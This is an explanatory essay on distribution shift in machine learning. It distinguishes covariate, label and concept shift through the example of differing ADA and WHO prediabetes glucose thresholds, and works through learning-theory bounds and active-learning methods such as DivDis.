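# Concept shift and label shift: what diverse pretraining data cannot fix

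## What can change between training and use: the inputs, the label frequencies or the labelling rule?

Dataset shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the data a predictive model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study it because it is common and can make a model that did well in testing perform badly in use. It can occur when a hospital buys a diagnostic program trained on another hospital's records, or when a bank keeps using a credit model through a recession. The inputs may look different, the categories may occur in different proportions, or people in the new setting may give a different correct answer for the same input. Developers often train models on very large and varied data in the hope that they will work well in new settings, but how far this can succeed depends on which of these changes has occurred.

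A supervised model learns from pairs. Each pair joins an input X, such as an image, a text or a row of measurements, to a label Y, such as a diagnosis. The source is the setting that supplied the training labels, and the target is the setting where people use the model. In either setting some pairs are common and others rare, and the joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

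P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the upper line, P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is how likely each label is for a given input. A classifier estimates P(Y|X). In the lower line, P(Y) is the frequency of each label, and P(X|Y) describes the inputs within a class, for example the range of appearances that melanomas have. Both lines describe the same pairs, so they always agree. They are useful because a change in the world often alters one factor and leaves the other alone. The definitions rest on this:

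- *Covariate shift*: the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same.
- *Label shift*: the frequencies of the labels P(Y) change while the inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stay the same.
- *Concept shift*: the labelling rule changes, so the same input tends to get a different correct label.

A labelling rule is the function or practice that assigns the correct label to each input in a given setting. It can be a written threshold, a grading manual or the labellers' habits. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, defines covariate and label shift in the same way and concept shift as a change in P(Y|X). Its opening example of distribution shift is a question about which football club Lionel Messi plays for. A model that finished training before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain, but the correct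 answer to the same question has since become Inter Miami.

### One blood test and two correct labels

One example is fasting plasma glucose, the concentration of sugar in the blood after at least eight hours without food. The American Diabetes Association (ADA) defines prediabetes as 100 to 125 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025). The World Health Organization (WHO) uses 110 to 125 mg/dL for the corresponding category in *Definition and diagnosis of diabetes mellitus and intermediate hyperglycemia* (2006). Both organizations diagnose diabetes at 126 mg/dL or above.

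WHO calls the category impaired fasting glucose. It does not recognise prediabetes as a formal diagnosis, according to Diabetes Voice, a publication of the International Diabetes Federation. Other bodies do use the word for the higher range. Diabetes Canada's *Screening & Diagnosis Algorithm For Type 2 Diabetes*, for example, lists 6.1 to 6.9 millimoles per litre (110 to 125 mg/dL) under "prediabetes". "Prediabetic" is therefore a fair shorthand for either range.

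A patient with a reading of 104 is prediabetic in a clinic that follows the ADA and normal in a clinic that follows WHO. Each label is correct in its own clinic. In practice, the ADA also allows diagnosis from a glucose test taken two hours after a sugary drink, or from HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the past two to three months. When the fasting value is the only input, the two rules give different labels for exactly the readings from 100 to 109.

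The ADA and WHO both used 110 until 2003, when the ADA lowered its threshold. It had analysed four study populations to find the value that predicted diabetes within five years with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity. It also wanted the category to overlap more with the one that the two-hour test defines. WHO's advisers looked at much the same evidence and kept 110. They had reservations about a purely statistical criterion and worried about the burden on health systems. They also pointed out that, in data from Mauritius and from the Pima people of Arizona, the patients added by the lower threshold had about half the risk of progressing to diabetes of those already included, roughly 15% against 30% over five years. Both bodies accept that risk rises continuously with glucose. They disagree about where to draw the line, and WHO concedes that any cut-point will be "somewhat arbitrary".

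The choice of criterion greatly changes the counts. In survey data that the WHO advisers cite, 11.8% of the Danish sample, 10.6% of the Indian one and 9.5% of the American one fall in the category under the advisers' own criterion. Under the ADA's criterion, the share is 37.6% in both Denmark and India, and 28.5% in the United States. About a quarter of the Danish sample would therefore get a different label with the same blood measurements.

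All three shifts can happen to a model that predicts this diagnosis. In an example of covariate shift, the model learns the ADA rule from a practice whose patients all have readings either below 90 or above 115. Any cut-off between those values fits the records perfectly, so the model may learn one at 108. It then makes mistakes at a clinic where most patients have readings between 95 and 112, even though the clinic follows the same rule. With more varied records, the model would have learned the right cut-off.

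Under label shift, four in ten patients might be prediabetic at the new clinic, compared with one in ten at the old practice, but the prediabetic patients at the two places would resemble each other, and so would the patients without prediabetes. Developers sometimes cause this shift themselves by training on equal numbers of cases and non-cases when cases are rare in real life.

Concept shift occurs if the new clinic follows the WHO rule instead. Even if its patients are the same people, everyone between 100 and 109 now has a different correct label, and a model that reproduced the ADA rule perfectly is wrong about all of them. In this case P(X) has not changed. P(Y) has changed because fewer people count as prediabetic, and P(X|Y) has changed because the prediabetic group has lost its lower readings. A change in label frequencies therefore does not prove label shift. An analyst who saw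 only that the Danish figure had more than trebled might mistake a change in the rule for a rise in disease.

### Label shift also moves P(Y|X)

Many definitions of concept shift stop at "P(Y|X) changes". That is not enough to tell it from label shift, because label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. The reason is Bayes' rule, which follows from setting the two ways of splitting P(X, Y) equal to each other:

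P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

If P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not, the left-hand side generally has to change too. With two labels the effect is easiest to see in odds:

odds of prediabetes given X = [P(X|prediabetic) / P(X|not prediabetic)] × [P(prediabetic) / P(not prediabetic)]

Label shift leaves the first bracket alone and changes the second.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a model predicts prediabetes from a questionnaire about age, weight and family history, without the laboratory value. 40% of prediabetic people and 10% of everyone else get a high score, so the first bracket is 4. At a practice where 10% of patients are prediabetic, the odds of prediabetes after a high score are 4 × 1/9, a probability of about 31%. At a clinic where 40% are prediabetic, the odds are 4 × 2/3, a probability of about 73%. The best single guess for a patient with a high score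 therefore changes from "not prediabetic" at the practice to "prediabetic" at the clinic.

Yet no individual patient's correct label has changed. A woman whose laboratory glucose is 95 is normal under the ADA rule at both places, whatever her questionnaire score. The guess has changed because the questionnaire gives incomplete information, so the best guess also depends on how common the condition is.

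If the model's input includes the laboratory reading, the effect disappears. Under the ADA rule, the probability of prediabetes at a reading of 104 is 1 whether the condition is rare or common, and label shift is then a special case of covariate shift. Label frequencies matter when the input doesn't fully determine the label. In practice this is usually the case, as with an X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a paragraph of text.

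One way to tell a changed labelling rule from changed label frequencies is to imagine moving a single case from the source to the target, with all the facts about it unchanged. If its correct label changes, the labelling rule has changed. If only the probability one would assign to that label changes, the rule is the same but the population is different.

Label shift is easier to correct than concept shift because P(X|Y) stays the same, so anyone who learns the new label frequencies can calculate the new P(Y|X) from the old one. Under concept shift, the old P(Y|X) is generally not enough to calculate the new one. For example, nobody could work out WHO's figure of 110 from records that doctors labelled at 100, however many there were. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) likewise see no clear solution to changed annotation practice without explicit assumptions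 about how the labelling changed. They expect that someone may have to recalibrate the labels or relabel part of the data.

### The names in use

The literature has many more names for shifts than kinds of shift. Statisticians, computer scientists and medical researchers encountered the same problems separately. Some of their names overlap in meaning, and sometimes the same name is used for different kinds of shift.

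Castro and colleagues classify the changes that can occur in medical imaging by the direction of cause and effect. Their test is whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A dermatologist who labels a mole "suspicious" from a picture might have written something else had the picture been different, so the image causes the label. The natural split is then P(X) P(Y|X), and the patient population or the annotation practice can change. If the label is a biopsy result, editing the image would not have changed it, and the disease causes the image. The natural split is then P(Y) P(X|Y), and the prevalence of the disease or the way it manifests in the body can change. The glucose example belongs with the dermatologist's note, because a different reading would have produced a different label.

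| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Other names | Name in medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y∣X) | feature shift | population shift |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X∣Y) | prior probability shift, target shift | prevalence shift |
| Concept shift | the labelling rule, and with it P(Y∣X) | nothing in general; P(X) may | concept drift, posterior drift, Y∣X-shift, sometimes conditional shift | annotation shift |
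| Change within the classes | P(X∣Y) | P(Y) may | sometimes conditional shift | manifestation shift |

These terms match only roughly. "Concept drift" usually implies a change over time, but two clinics can follow different labelling rules on the same day. "Posterior drift" and "Y|X-shift" refer to any change in P(Y|X), whatever the cause, so a measured Y|X-shift does not by itself show that anyone adopted a new rule. Castro and colleagues define some of their terms using the patient's true anatomy, which the image shows imperfectly, and use a separate term, "acquisition shift", for a change of scanner or imaging protocol.

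"Conditional shift" is the term most likely to mislead, because it is used in two ways. Yang and colleagues use it as a synonym for concept shift. For Castro and colleagues, it corresponds to manifestation shift, in which the inputs within a class change. For example, the same disease, under the same definition, may look different in another group of patients. Manifestation shift can also change P(Y|X) even if the labelling rule stays the same, and it fits none of the three main definitions.

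The term "label shift" is also used inconsistently. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review methods for spotting inputs unlike the training data. They illustrate label shift with a new class whose arrival moves the boundary between the old ones, but a few lines later they give the standard formula, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. These are different situations, because a new class has no examples in the training data. There is therefore no P(X|Y) for it to carry over, and adjusting label frequencies will not teach a model to recognise it.

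New classes cause a similar problem in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), which recognises only two main types of shift, covariate shift and "concept/semantic" shift, and has no separate category for label shift. The paper attributes concept shift to new classes appearing, as when a classifier trained on dogs and cats is shown a fox, but formally defines it as a change in P(Y|X). The fox adds a new class and leaves the labels of dogs and cats unchanged, whereas in the glucose example the two classes stay the same and a large group of people moves from one to the other.

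The surveys also differ on whether the input distribution, P(X), must stay the same in a concept shift. Hodge and colleagues require it to, while Tamang and colleagues do not. The looser definition fits practice better, since a new rule often arrives together with new patients or new equipment. Because usage varies, a paper's formula is a better guide to its meaning than the term it uses. In the strict sense, label shift changes how often the labels occur but not the rule that assigns them.

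### Pretraining, adaptation and the hope of robustness

Pretraining is training on a large general dataset before anyone adapts the model to a particular task. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting "foundation models" as a base that developers adapt to many uses. One way to adapt them is fine-tuning, which continues training on labelled examples of the task and changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Another is prompting, in which the user adds an instruction or a few worked examples with their labels to the input and the parameters stay the same. Researchers call the use of such examples in-context learning.

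Developers pretrain models on varied data in the hope that they will be robust, meaning that they stay accurate when the setting changes. This is reasonable because a vision model trained only on daytime pictures may fail at night, while one also trained on pictures from night, fog and cheap cameras will meet fewer unfamiliar conditions. For population shift, Castro and colleagues state that a predictor from one population is equally valid in another if P(Y|X) is the same in both and the training data cover the range of cases in the target. Larger and more varied data widen that range, but there is no guarantee beyond it. Yang and colleagues report that, for systems that look up documents while answering, fewer questions fall outside the collection's coverage as it grows larger and more diverse. They still regard even the largest models as "fundamentally bounded by their training data".

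This reasoning is about coverage of inputs, so it suits the practice whose records had a gap between 90 and 115, which more varied readings would fill. A clinic that switches from the ADA's cutoff to WHO's has no such gap. A large collection of medical text may well include both bodies' criteria, and a reading of 104 is the same input under either.

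## Can one model satisfy two labelling rules that disagree?

A predictor that receives only a fasting glucose reading must give every reading of 104 the same label, so it will be wrong at either the ADA clinic or the WHO clinic. Adding up these errors over all patients gives a lower limit on error that more training data cannot reduce.

### The disagreement bound

Let A and B be two labelling rules, each of which assigns one label to every input, and let h be any predictor that sees only the input. Suppose for now that each input is equally common in both settings. Write error(h, A) for the probability that h(X) differs from A(X), and error(h, B) for the probability that it differs from B(X). Let q be the share of inputs on which the rules disagree:

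q = P(A(X) ≠ B(X))

The proof counts errors input by input.

1. On a disputed input x, A(x) and B(x) are different labels. The prediction h(x) can match one of them at most, so it is an error under at least one rule.
2. On an undisputed input, the prediction is either right under both rules or wrong under both. The count there is zero at best.
3. Weight each input by how often it occurs and add up the errors under both rules. The disputed inputs have a total weight of q, and each contributes at least one error.

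Therefore:

error(h, A) + error(h, B) ≥ q

The predictor's two errors add up to at least q, so the larger one is at least q/2.

With two possible labels, the sum is exactly q for any predictor that is right on all the undisputed inputs, but with three or more it can be higher, because h may return a label that neither rule assigns. Answering at random can't bring the sum below q either. On a disputed input, the chances of matching A and of matching B add up to at most 1, so the two chances of error add up to at least 1.

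In the glucose example, suppose that 20% of patients have readings from 100 to 109. This share is invented, but it is close to the 19% implied by the American survey figures in the previous section. Any predictor that sees only the reading then has error rates at the two clinics that add up to at least 20%, so the higher one is at least 10%. A cut-off that divides the disputed patients in half can achieve 10% at both clinics, but it follows neither organization's rule. In the Danish sample, the two criteria disagree on about 26% of people, so the higher error rate would be at least 13%.

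The proof does not depend on how h was obtained. A developer could train on ten million patients from every country and the limit would be the same. Changing the mix of patients in the training data would not change q, which depends on the mix at the clinics.

### Would a large enough model escape?

This limit holds for every function of the input, including the very complicated ones that a network with billions of parameters can represent, so adding parameters can't remove it. A model pretrained on medical text may be able to recite both criteria, but if it sees only the number 104, it can't tell which one applies, and neither could a doctor who knew both.

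Changing the input or the output does help. If the input also names the clinic or its guideline, "104, ADA" and "104, WHO" are different inputs, and the rules no longer conflict on either. A later section covers how well this works. Labelled examples in a prompt are also part of the input. Alternatively, the model could answer "prediabetic under the ADA rule, normal under WHO's", or decline to answer for the disputed 20%. Both options avoid the error, but someone at the clinic then has to choose the rule.

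### When the two settings have different inputs

Real clinics rarely have identical patients. Let a(x) be how common input x is where rule A applies, and b(x) how common it is where rule B applies. A predictor that follows B on a disputed input makes errors with weight a(x) in the first setting, and one that follows A makes errors with weight b(x) in the other. The cheaper choice costs the smaller of the two weights, so:

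error(h, A) + error(h, B) ≥ m, where m is the sum of min(a(x), b(x)) over all disputed inputs

For continuous measurements, an integral replaces the sum. When the two settings have the same inputs, m equals q. When they share no disputed input, m is zero, because the input is enough to determine which rule applies.

Suppose that 20% of patients at the ADA clinic are in the disputed band but only 8% at the WHO clinic, and that readings within the band are distributed the same way at both. The two error rates then sum to at least 8%. Following the ADA rule reaches this minimum, with no errors at the ADA clinic and 8% at the WHO clinic. No predictor can get its worse error down to half of m, which is 4% here. The best compromise follows the ADA rule on about 71% of the band and has an error of 5.7% at each clinic.

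Record-keeping details such as units can decide whether the inputs overlap. If the ADA clinic records 104 mg/dL and the WHO clinic records the same concentration as 5.8 mmol/L, the clinics share no inputs. A function that labels 104 "prediabetic" and 5.8 "normal" matches both clinics' labels. If a data engineer then converts all records to mg/dL, a routine step in data cleaning, the inputs coincide again and the conflict returns.

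*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical example of the same effect. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. A classifier that assigns label 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ is perfect in both settings. Shifting both sets of inputs onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes their distributions match exactly, but the two rules then give opposite labels at every point, so any classifier's source and target errors sum to 1. A popular family of methods trains a network to represent source and target inputs so similarly that they can't be told apart. The example shows that such a method can remove the information that kept the two rules from conflicting.

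### What a model learns from pooled labels

Developers often combine labelled data from many places. Suppose 70% of the records come from ADA clinics and 30% from WHO clinics. Suppose also that both groups see the same mix of patients, with 20% in the disputed band. All the labels agree outside the band. At each reading inside it, 70% of the labels are "prediabetic" and 30% are "normal".

Most classifiers output a probability, p, and developers train them to minimize log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. In the band, the average loss is:

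−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7, so the best output for every patient in the band is 0.7. More records of the same kind only bring the model closer to 0.7.

This output of 0.7 is well calibrated by the usual standard, since 70% of the pooled patients who receive it are recorded as "prediabetic". But it is wrong at every individual clinic, where the share is either 100% or 0%. The 0.7 reflects the share of records that came from ADA clinics, not the patient's health.

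If the software reports "prediabetic" whenever the probability is above 0.5, its error is 0% under the ADA rule and 20% under WHO's. If it instead picked "prediabetic" at random 70% of the time within the band, the errors would be 6% and 14%, which again add up to 20%. Other mixtures give the following results with the 0.5 threshold:

| Share of records from ADA clinics | Best output in the band | Reported label | Error under the ADA rule | Error under the WHO rule | Error on pooled test records |
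|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | prediabetic | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 70% | 0.70 | prediabetic | 0% | 20% | 6% |
| 51% | 0.51 | prediabetic | 0% | 20% | 9.8% |
| 49% | 0.49 | normal | 20% | 0% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 0.30 | normal | 20% | 0% | 6% |

The model applies the rule with more records to every patient in the band where the two rules disagree. The test error on pooled records is therefore lowest when the minority group of records is smallest. With 90% of records from ADA clinics, the developer would measure an error of only 2%, while one patient in five at a WHO clinic would get the wrong label. Reporting the error separately for each clinic would reveal the problem.

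### The joint-error term in learning theory

Learning theorists study this kind of problem under the name "domain adaptation", which means training a model in one setting for use in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a widely used upper limit on the target error of a classifier with two labels. It holds for every model h in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers:

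target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½D + λ

D measures how different the inputs are. Take two models from the class and compare how often they disagree with each other on source inputs and on target inputs. The largest gap that any pair of models can produce is ½D. The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest total that a single model in the class can achieve over both settings:

λ = the minimum over h of [source error(h) + target error(h)]

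To prove the bound, let h\* be the model that achieves this minimum. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either h\* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus their rate of disagreement on target inputs. By the definition of D, that rate is at most ½D higher than their rate of disagreement on source inputs. The models can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

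In the glucose example with identical patients, a model that has learned the ADA rule perfectly has zero source error, and D is also zero. By the disagreement bound, λ is 20%. The theorem therefore guarantees a target error of at most 20%, which is exactly the model's error at the WHO clinic.

More data can reduce the source error. It also shrinks the term that Ben-David and colleagues include for the uncertainty in estimating D from a finite sample. λ doesn't shrink, because it depends only on the two settings and the class of models. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that bringing the source and target inputs closer together can be insufficient when no model has a low error in both settings.

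More varied source data can lower λ without lowering the error on the target. Suppose the developer adds so many patients with very low and very high readings that only 1% of source patients are in the disputed band. λ falls to 1%, because a model that follows the WHO rule now mislabels only 1% of source patients. But the ADA and WHO rules now disagree on 1% of source patients and 20% of target patients, so ½D is at least 19%. The sum of λ and ½D is still at least 20%, and the model that has learned the ADA rule still mislabels 20% of the WHO clinic's patients.

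A large λ does not always mean that two rules conflict. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) describes source and target inputs that alternate along a line, like odd and even house numbers. Every source input has label 0 and every target input has label 1. No input occurs in both settings, so m is zero. But if the inputs are closely spaced and the class contains only models that divide the line at a single point, λ is close to 1. A more flexible model could label each input separately and make no errors. The objection about large models is therefore partly right, because greater capacity can lower λ, but not below m. The same paper proves that, without target labels, no algorithm can guarantee success from similar inputs alone, because the joint error must also be low.

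λ is also hard to measure, because its definition includes the target error. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it well would not need to adapt a source model in the first place. In their own experiments, on Amazon product reviews, they treated λ as negligible. This was reasonable for their task, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same in reviews of books and of kitchenware. It would not be reasonable for two clinics with different guidelines.

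Zhao and colleagues prove a related bound in which the average difference between the two labelling rules replaces λ. This average doesn't depend on the class of models, and in the glucose example it is again 20%. However, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that it is not well defined when some inputs occur in only one setting. We cannot learn from source data how the source rule would label an input that never occurs there, so the average could take almost any value. They instead use entropic optimal transport to pair source inputs with nearby target inputs, and compare the labels within each pair. They can estimate the result from labelled samples from both settings. But it doesn't measure only changes in the rule, because the method may pair a patient at 98 with one at 102, whose labels differ even when both clinics follow the ADA.

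### What labels made under another rule are worth

A developer who has many source labels and a few target labels can train on both and choose how much weight each set gets. Ben-David and colleagues derive a bound on the error in this case. Source labels reduce the random error from a small sample, but they add a penalty roughly proportional to their weight times (½D + λ), which does not shrink with more source data. Once there are enough target labels, the bound is lowest when the source data gets no weight, even if the supply of it is infinite. For a linear classifier with 1,600 word features and a total divergence of 0.715, values close to those in the review experiments, this happens at about 3,130 target examples. The threshold comes from an upper limit on error, so it is only a rough guide to when a real model should drop its source data.

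A more optimistic result comes from Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*. They study "posterior drift", in which P(Y|X) differs between source and target while the inputs cover the same range with broadly similar frequencies. Let s(x) be the probability of label 1 at input x in the source, and t(x) the probability in the target. Two conditions link them:

(s(x) − ½)(t(x) − ½) ≥ 0

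|s(x) − ½| ≥ C |t(x) − ½|^γ

C is a positive constant. γ, which Cai and Wei call the relative signal exponent, measures how clearly the source labels indicate the right answer compared with the target labels. A smaller γ means clearer source labels. They also assume that t(x) changes gradually, with a smoothness β between 0 and 1, and that few inputs have a t(x) very close to ½. A larger parameter α means fewer such inputs.

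With S source labels, T target labels and d input variables, the best achievable excess error, meaning error above that of the best possible target classifier, is proportional to:

(S^r + T)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), where r = (2β+d)/(2γβ+d)

This is a minimax rate, which describes the best method's performance in the worst case that the assumptions allow. Cai and Wei achieve it with a weighted vote among the nearest source and target examples. They call S^r the "effective sample size" of the source data, because S source labels help as much as S^r target labels, up to a constant factor. With two input variables and β = 1, r is 2/(1 + γ). In that case, 10,000 source labels are worth about 10,000 target labels if γ is 1, and about 100 if γ is 3. If γ is 0.3, which might happen when experts labelled the source and careless volunteers labelled the target, they are worth about 1.4 million.

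Even with no target labels, the excess error goes to zero as S grows. This would be impossible if the source and target rules conflicted, but the first condition requires both settings to have the same best label at every input. It does so because the product of (s(x) − ½) and (t(x) − ½) is negative whenever one setting favours label 1 and the other label 0. *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model* (Liu, Li and Shang, 2020) extends the result, finds faster rates when s(x) is also smooth, and states explicitly that the two best classifiers are essentially the same.

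The condition suits crowdsourcing, one of Cai and Wei's examples. Paid online workers may label less accurately than experts, but if they do better than chance on every item, their majority answer is still right. The condition fails in the disputed glucose band, where s(x) is 1 and t(x) is 0. It can also fail under label shift. In the previous section's questionnaire example, the probability of prediabetes after a high score was 31% at one practice and 73% at another clinic, which are on opposite sides of ½. Cai and Wei also mention concept drift as an application, but their theorem covers it only if the more likely label at each input stays the same.

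A value of 0.7 in the source can therefore come from labelling errors or from a mixture of rules, and the records at a reading of 104 aren't enough to tell which. If clerks who follow the ADA rule enter the wrong label 30% of the time, 70% of the records at 104 will be "prediabetic", and a majority vote recovers the ADA rule. If the records come from both ADA and WHO clinics, the share may also be 70%, but the majority vote is wrong for every WHO patient in the band.

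### When more source data raises the target error

Judged by accuracy alone, training on labels made under another rule can be worse than having no labels. In the Danish survey sample, a program that called everyone normal would disagree with the WHO advisers' criterion on 11.8% of people, while a program that had learned the ADA rule perfectly would disagree with it on 25.8%. This is not a reason to prefer the first program, because accuracy ignores the harm of missing every case.

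Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, worked out exactly when this happens for ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input variables, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. In their model, the inputs have the same distribution in the source and the target, but the correct weights are a list w in the source and a different list v in the target. They describe the change with κ, the length of v divided by the length of w, and θ, the angle between v and w. If κ is 1 and θ is zero, the rule has not changed.

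With no data, the penalty sets all the weights to zero, so the model always predicts zero. With infinite source data, it learns w exactly. When the input variables are independent and equally variable, the squared errors in the target are:

no data: κ²|w|²

infinite source data: (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²)|w|²

Subtracting one error from the other shows that infinite source data is better than none only if κ cos θ > ½. If the target weights point in the same direction as the source weights but are 0.8 times as large, infinite source data reduces the error from 0.64 to 0.04, in units of |w|². If they are 0.4 times as large, it raises the error from 0.16 to 0.36. If only the direction differs, source data helps up to an angle of 60 degrees. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the target error either only rises or only falls as source data increases, provided that the penalty is optimal for the source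 and the numbers of variables and examples are both very large. Below the threshold, every additional source example therefore increases the target error. Noise in the source labels affects how fast this happens but not where the threshold is.

When some input variables vary much more than others, adding source data can make the error fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. A model learns the effects of highly variable inputs from few examples but needs more to learn those of less variable inputs. If the rule has changed for the less variable inputs, source data helps at first, then does harm once the model starts to learn their outdated effects. If the rule has changed for the highly variable inputs, the harm comes first.

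When the outputs are numbers instead of labels, a model can compromise between the two rules. If the rules give the values a and b for an input, the model can predict the midpoint, which has a squared error of (a − b)²/4 under each rule. Any other prediction has a larger error under at least one rule. Some error is therefore still unavoidable when the rules disagree, but the midpoint's error is half the expected error of picking a or b at random with equal probability.

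Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They pretrained a small transformer on about a million different linear rules with 32 input variables. Each prompt contained examples of one rule, followed by a new input whose value the model had to predict. In the tests, the examples followed w, but the correct value for the new input followed v. The errors closely matched the theory, and when the change of rule was large, longer prompts made the predictions worse. After pretraining on a million rules, the model could fit whichever rule the examples followed, but it could not detect that the new input followed a different one.

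The variety of the pretraining data did affect how well transformers handled inputs with unequal variability. Those pretrained on such inputs did better in the tests than those pretrained on equally variable inputs, whose errors rose to much higher peaks as the prompt grew. The first group had learned to weigh the inputs better, which reduced the effect of the changed rule but gave them no information about the new rule.

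Nguyen and colleagues also tested image classifiers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They broke each test image down into statistical components and shuffled the less variable ones between images, so that these no longer carried information about the label. When only a few components remained informative, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate. This shift is artificial because it makes part of the input useless without changing the definition of a "7" or a shoe. The result supports the finding that more source data can do harm, but the exact threshold of ½ is specific to the linear model and depends on comparing the trained model with one that predicts zero. A pretrained model starts from a better guess than zero, so a smaller change in the labelling rule could be enough to make source labels harmful.

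## Can unlabelled inputs reveal the labelling rule?

A model can learn the wrong rule even when all its training labels are correct. For example, the ADA practice's records have no readings from 90 to 115, so they fit a cut-off of 110 as well as one of 100. More labels would show which rule is right, but experts have to produce them. Unlabelled inputs are much cheaper, and a hospital may hold millions of scans that nobody has labelled for the task.

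### What a list of unlabelled readings contains

Suppose the developer receives 1,000 glucose readings from a new clinic, without diagnoses, and 300 of them lie between 100 and 109. If the ADA and WHO rules are the only candidates, the developer knows that the rules disagree on 30% of the clinic's patients. But the readings would be the same whichever rule the clinic followed. The developer could identify the rule from the diagnosis of a single patient with a reading of 104.

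The developer needs more labels when there are more candidate rules, but not many if they pick the patients well. The practice's records leave 27 candidates for the lowest reading that counts as prediabetic, the whole numbers from 90 to 116. Each diagnosis of a patient in the middle of the remaining range eliminates about half the candidates, so five diagnoses identify the cut-off.

Methods that choose which inputs to label go by the name of active learning. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes an algorithm from 1994 that requests labels only for inputs on which the surviving rules disagree. The number of labels it needs depends on the disagreement coefficient:

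θ = the largest value of D(r)/r over all r > ε

Here ε is the error that the developer will accept, and D(r) is the share of inputs on which at least two rules with an error of at most r disagree. For a single cut-off, θ is at most 2, because every rule with an error of at most r has its cut-off within a band that holds a share r of the patients on each side of the true cut-off. The share of inputs on which the rules disagree then shrinks as fast as the error does. For more complicated rules θ can be much larger, in which case choosing which inputs to label saves fewer labels.

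Choosing cases at random wastes labels. In the example, 70% of randomly chosen patients would fall outside the disputed band, where their diagnoses cannot distinguish the ADA rule from WHO's. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) estimates that random choice requires more labels than always labelling the case that eliminates the most rival rules, by a factor of one over the disputed share (about 3.3 here). The estimate is empirical and has no worst-case guarantee.

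### Training several rules and choosing one

Nobody can write down all the candidate rules for labelling photographs. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method that finds some of them automatically. In the paper's example, every cow is photographed on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background would both label these photographs without error. The two would disagree about a cow in the desert, so the label of one such picture shows which is right.

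Ordinary training produces one classifier, usually the one that uses the most conspicuous feature. DivDis trains a network with several outputs, or heads, each of which computes its own rule and must fit the source labels. On unlabelled target images, the training penalises the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which measures how much knowing one prediction helps to predict another and is zero when they are statistically independent. Rewarding disagreement alone would let one head reverse another's answers while using the same feature. A further penalty discourages heads from giving every target image the same label. Someone then labels the few target images on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the most accurate head.

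In one test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the training data, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half of the image predicted the label. In the target data, the pairing was random and the vehicle determined the label. Existing methods scored 50%, no better than guessing, while DivDis exceeded 75%. One target label was enough to find the better head. In similar tests with ordinary photographs, DivDis with four target labels outperformed two methods that used 128. In one of these tests, the training data showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. Two independently trained models reached 34.8%, and using target labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background.

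A single model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which images need labels. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a misleading cue can be confident and wrong. For example, a classifier that relies on the background would confidently label a cow in the desert as a camel. A procedure that requests labels only for uncertain cases would therefore skip this image, even though it is the most informative one.

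Lee and colleagues also chose a head without target labels, by inspecting which part of a training image each head used. This worked for the digits and vehicles because the researchers already knew that the vehicle mattered. They supplied the information about the rule, and the unlabelled images only helped produce the candidate heads.

The method also depends heavily on which unlabelled images are available. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement directly. DivDis worked best when the misleading cue and the correct one agreed on half of the unlabelled images, and D-BAT when they never agreed. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the two cues agree on every unlabelled image, neither method can tell them apart. Using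 the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement. Pretraining thus affects which rules the method proposes, but if the correct rule is not among them, target labels can only be used to choose the best of the incorrect ones.

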